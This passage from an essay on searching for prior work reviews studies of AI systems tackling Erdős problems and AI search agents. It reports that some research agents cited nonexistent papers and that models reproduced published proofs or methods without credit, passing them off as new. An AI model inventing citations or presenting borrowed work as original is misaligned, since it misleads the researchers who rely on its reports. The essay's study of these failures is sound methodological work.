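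Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give the most careful account of the difficulty. In December 2025 they ran a Google DeepMind system on all 700 problems then marked open. It produced 212 answers that it judged potentially correct, and mathematicians gave a definite verdict on 200 of them:

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
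| Correct, with a solution already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |

In five of the nine old cases, the system itself found the published solution. In the other four, it produced a proof, and people later found the earlier solution. Nine solutions had once appeared new, but that number fell as people located older papers. Checking whether a solution was already known, and whether it answered the intended question, took longer than any other part of the project.

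The older sources were in unlikely places. Problem 397 is a variant of a 2012 question from China's selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The answer to problem 1089 was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Scientific American credits Google's Gemini model with finding that remark, but Feng and colleagues list the problem among those where people found the older source after the system had produced its own proof.

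An AI proof can match an older one because the model reinvented it, or because the model learned it in training and reproduced it without credit. Feng and colleagues call the second possibility "subconscious plagiarism". They read the system's reasoning logs and found no sign of copying, but they could not rule out that it had learned the solutions in training. Historians have the same difficulty with a human inventor who may once have seen a paper.

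In one case, it seems likely that GPT-5 borrowed a proof. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked it about codes that avoid a certain pattern in networks, and after several wrong arguments it gave an elegant proof of a lower bound. They later learned that Noga Alon had posted exactly the same proof almost three years earlier. When they asked a fresh copy of the model about the question, it named Alon's paper.

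AI systems have since found new answers as well as old ones. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture with tools from a distant branch of mathematics. As AI systems produce more proofs, people have to check more of them against earlier work.

### How much do AI searches miss?

Successful searches get more attention than failed ones. Tao (2026) made this point about AI attempts to solve open problems, where the true success rate in January 2026 was one or two percent. To estimate what a search misses, a researcher needs to list in advance what it should find.

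For *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues asked 184 researchers about 207 of their own recent computer science projects. The researchers confirmed or rewrote descriptions of the questions they had started with, and marked which earlier papers had helped or could have helped. Search systems then had to find those papers among about 191,000, all older than the project. The best ordinary system placed 48% of them in its top 20 results. Agents that used a language model to run repeated searches managed 42%. Claude Fable 5.1, a much newer model that may have seen the finished projects in training, reached 51%.

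Papers that the researchers had rejected were at least as similar to the question as the ones they credited, so ranking papers by topic similarity does little to identify the useful ones. Almost half of the credited papers came from outside the project's own subject area. The answers rely on hindsight, and other fields may differ, but this is the closest available test of finding useful work under an unfamiliar name.

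The same study casts some doubt on the first step of the procedure. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword 100 of the questions before searching, but this did not consistently improve the results. When the model instead made up an abstract for the ideal paper and the system searched for similar text, recall fell by about 20 percentage points. However, GPT-4.1 is an old model, and it had no list of other occupations or their terms. Restating a question probably helps more when it leads the researcher to a new field than when it only supplies synonyms.

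Restating a problem can also mislead, so it is safer to search with the original wording as well. Nature reports that people who had worked on Erdős problem 1196 began by translating it into the language of probability, but an AI model solved it as originally worded.

In another test, on an older and narrower subject, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) asked seven AI research agents to find the experimental papers behind a 2006 review of how calcium binds to a heart protein (*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*). The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, found 53.7% of the 19 papers on average, though single runs ranged from 37% to 74%. GPT-5.5 found 38.9%. Two agents cited papers that do not exist, in 27 of 60 citations for Qwen3.7-Plus and 20 of 69 for GLM-5.2. All seven agents missed papers, but the other five invented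 none, so false references are now mainly a problem with particular products.

A search can cover hundreds of papers and still miss every relevant one. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), three search agents found no correct papers for 20 of 1,111 questions, although each agent looked at an average of between 408 and 895 papers per question on those 20.

### AI-generated ideas that repeat earlier work

Some research proposals written by language models repeat earlier work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 50 AI-written proposals and papers to 13 specialists and told them to look for copying. The specialists found that 36% either matched an earlier method step by step or borrowed heavily from a few papers without credit. The original researchers confirmed the match for 24%. The rest of the 36% includes cases where those researchers could not be reached.

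An earlier study found that experts rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones. Those experts had no reason to suspect copying, which may explain much of the difference. But Gupta and Pruthi's specialists examined no human proposals, so nobody can tell from their study whether people would have done better. The proposals also came from 2024 models, and the rate of copying may be different now.

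Automatic checks helped little. The system that wrote most of the proposals compared each one with similar published papers, but this removed only about 1% of them. That weakens the more reassuring result in *AgentRxiv* (2025), where three plagiarism detectors flagged none of the best papers from another AI system. People who read those papers found some new elements, but mostly small changes to existing algorithms.

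A researcher who gets an idea from a model should search for earlier work on it as carefully as they would for any other idea. Guruswami and Gopalan's experience suggests that an easy first check is to ask in a new session whether anyone has already published it.

### Checking the match and deciding when to stop

A promising paper may still answer a different question. The 1984 paper on subharmonic functions settles problem 515 only if its definition allows the function to drop to minus infinity at some points, and Sawhney and Sellke had to read it closely to confirm that it does. The 50 answers that missed Erdős's meaning also addressed a different question. Listing the paper's assumptions beside those of the researcher's own problem can help reveal a mismatch. For example, the optimizer's curse analysis assumes that each estimate is right on average, but a reward model may be badly wrong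 about unusual answers.

Specialists are good at recognising useful papers. In a small check on one project, Kim and colleagues found that co-authors independently picked out 43 to 60% of the papers that the first author had credited, and that 84 to 88% of their picks agreed with the first author's. The co-authors chose from a list of candidates, so the check didn't test whether they could find the papers themselves. Specialists can also overlook relevant work, even their own. When the mathematician Martin Hairer contributed an unpublished problem to a test of AI systems in 2026, he forgot about a partial proof on an old version of his website.

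Comparing two separate searches gives a rough estimate of how many relevant papers both missed. Suppose one search finds 20 relevant papers, another finds 15, and 10 appear in both. The first search found 10 of the second one's 15, or two thirds, so its 20 papers are probably about two thirds of a total of 30. Together the searches found 25, which leaves about five. This assumes the searches are independent. Two tools that rank papers by similar wording will tend to miss the same ones, so the true number will be higher. A keyword search and a conversation with a specialist make a better pair.

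A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than it seems that a problem is unsolved. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone has already solved a problem, and a tool finds existing solutions half the time. After one failed search, the chance is still 33%, and after a second, independent failure, it is 20%. In October 2025, Sawhney and Sellke searched for existing solutions to every open Erdős problem, yet Feng and colleagues came across nine more old solutions in their December run, although the list had grown slightly in the meantime.

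How thoroughly to search depends on how much work a duplicate would waste. An afternoon of searching is enough for a weekend experiment, while a two-year project justifies writing to specialists in several fields. Failed searches are also worth publishing. Bloom, Tao and others began to post theirs on the Erdős site, where Sawhney and Sellke describe them as a "soft certificate" that no solution is in print. Alignment researchers could list the fields and terms they searched in their papers, so that a reader who knows another name for the idea can supply it.
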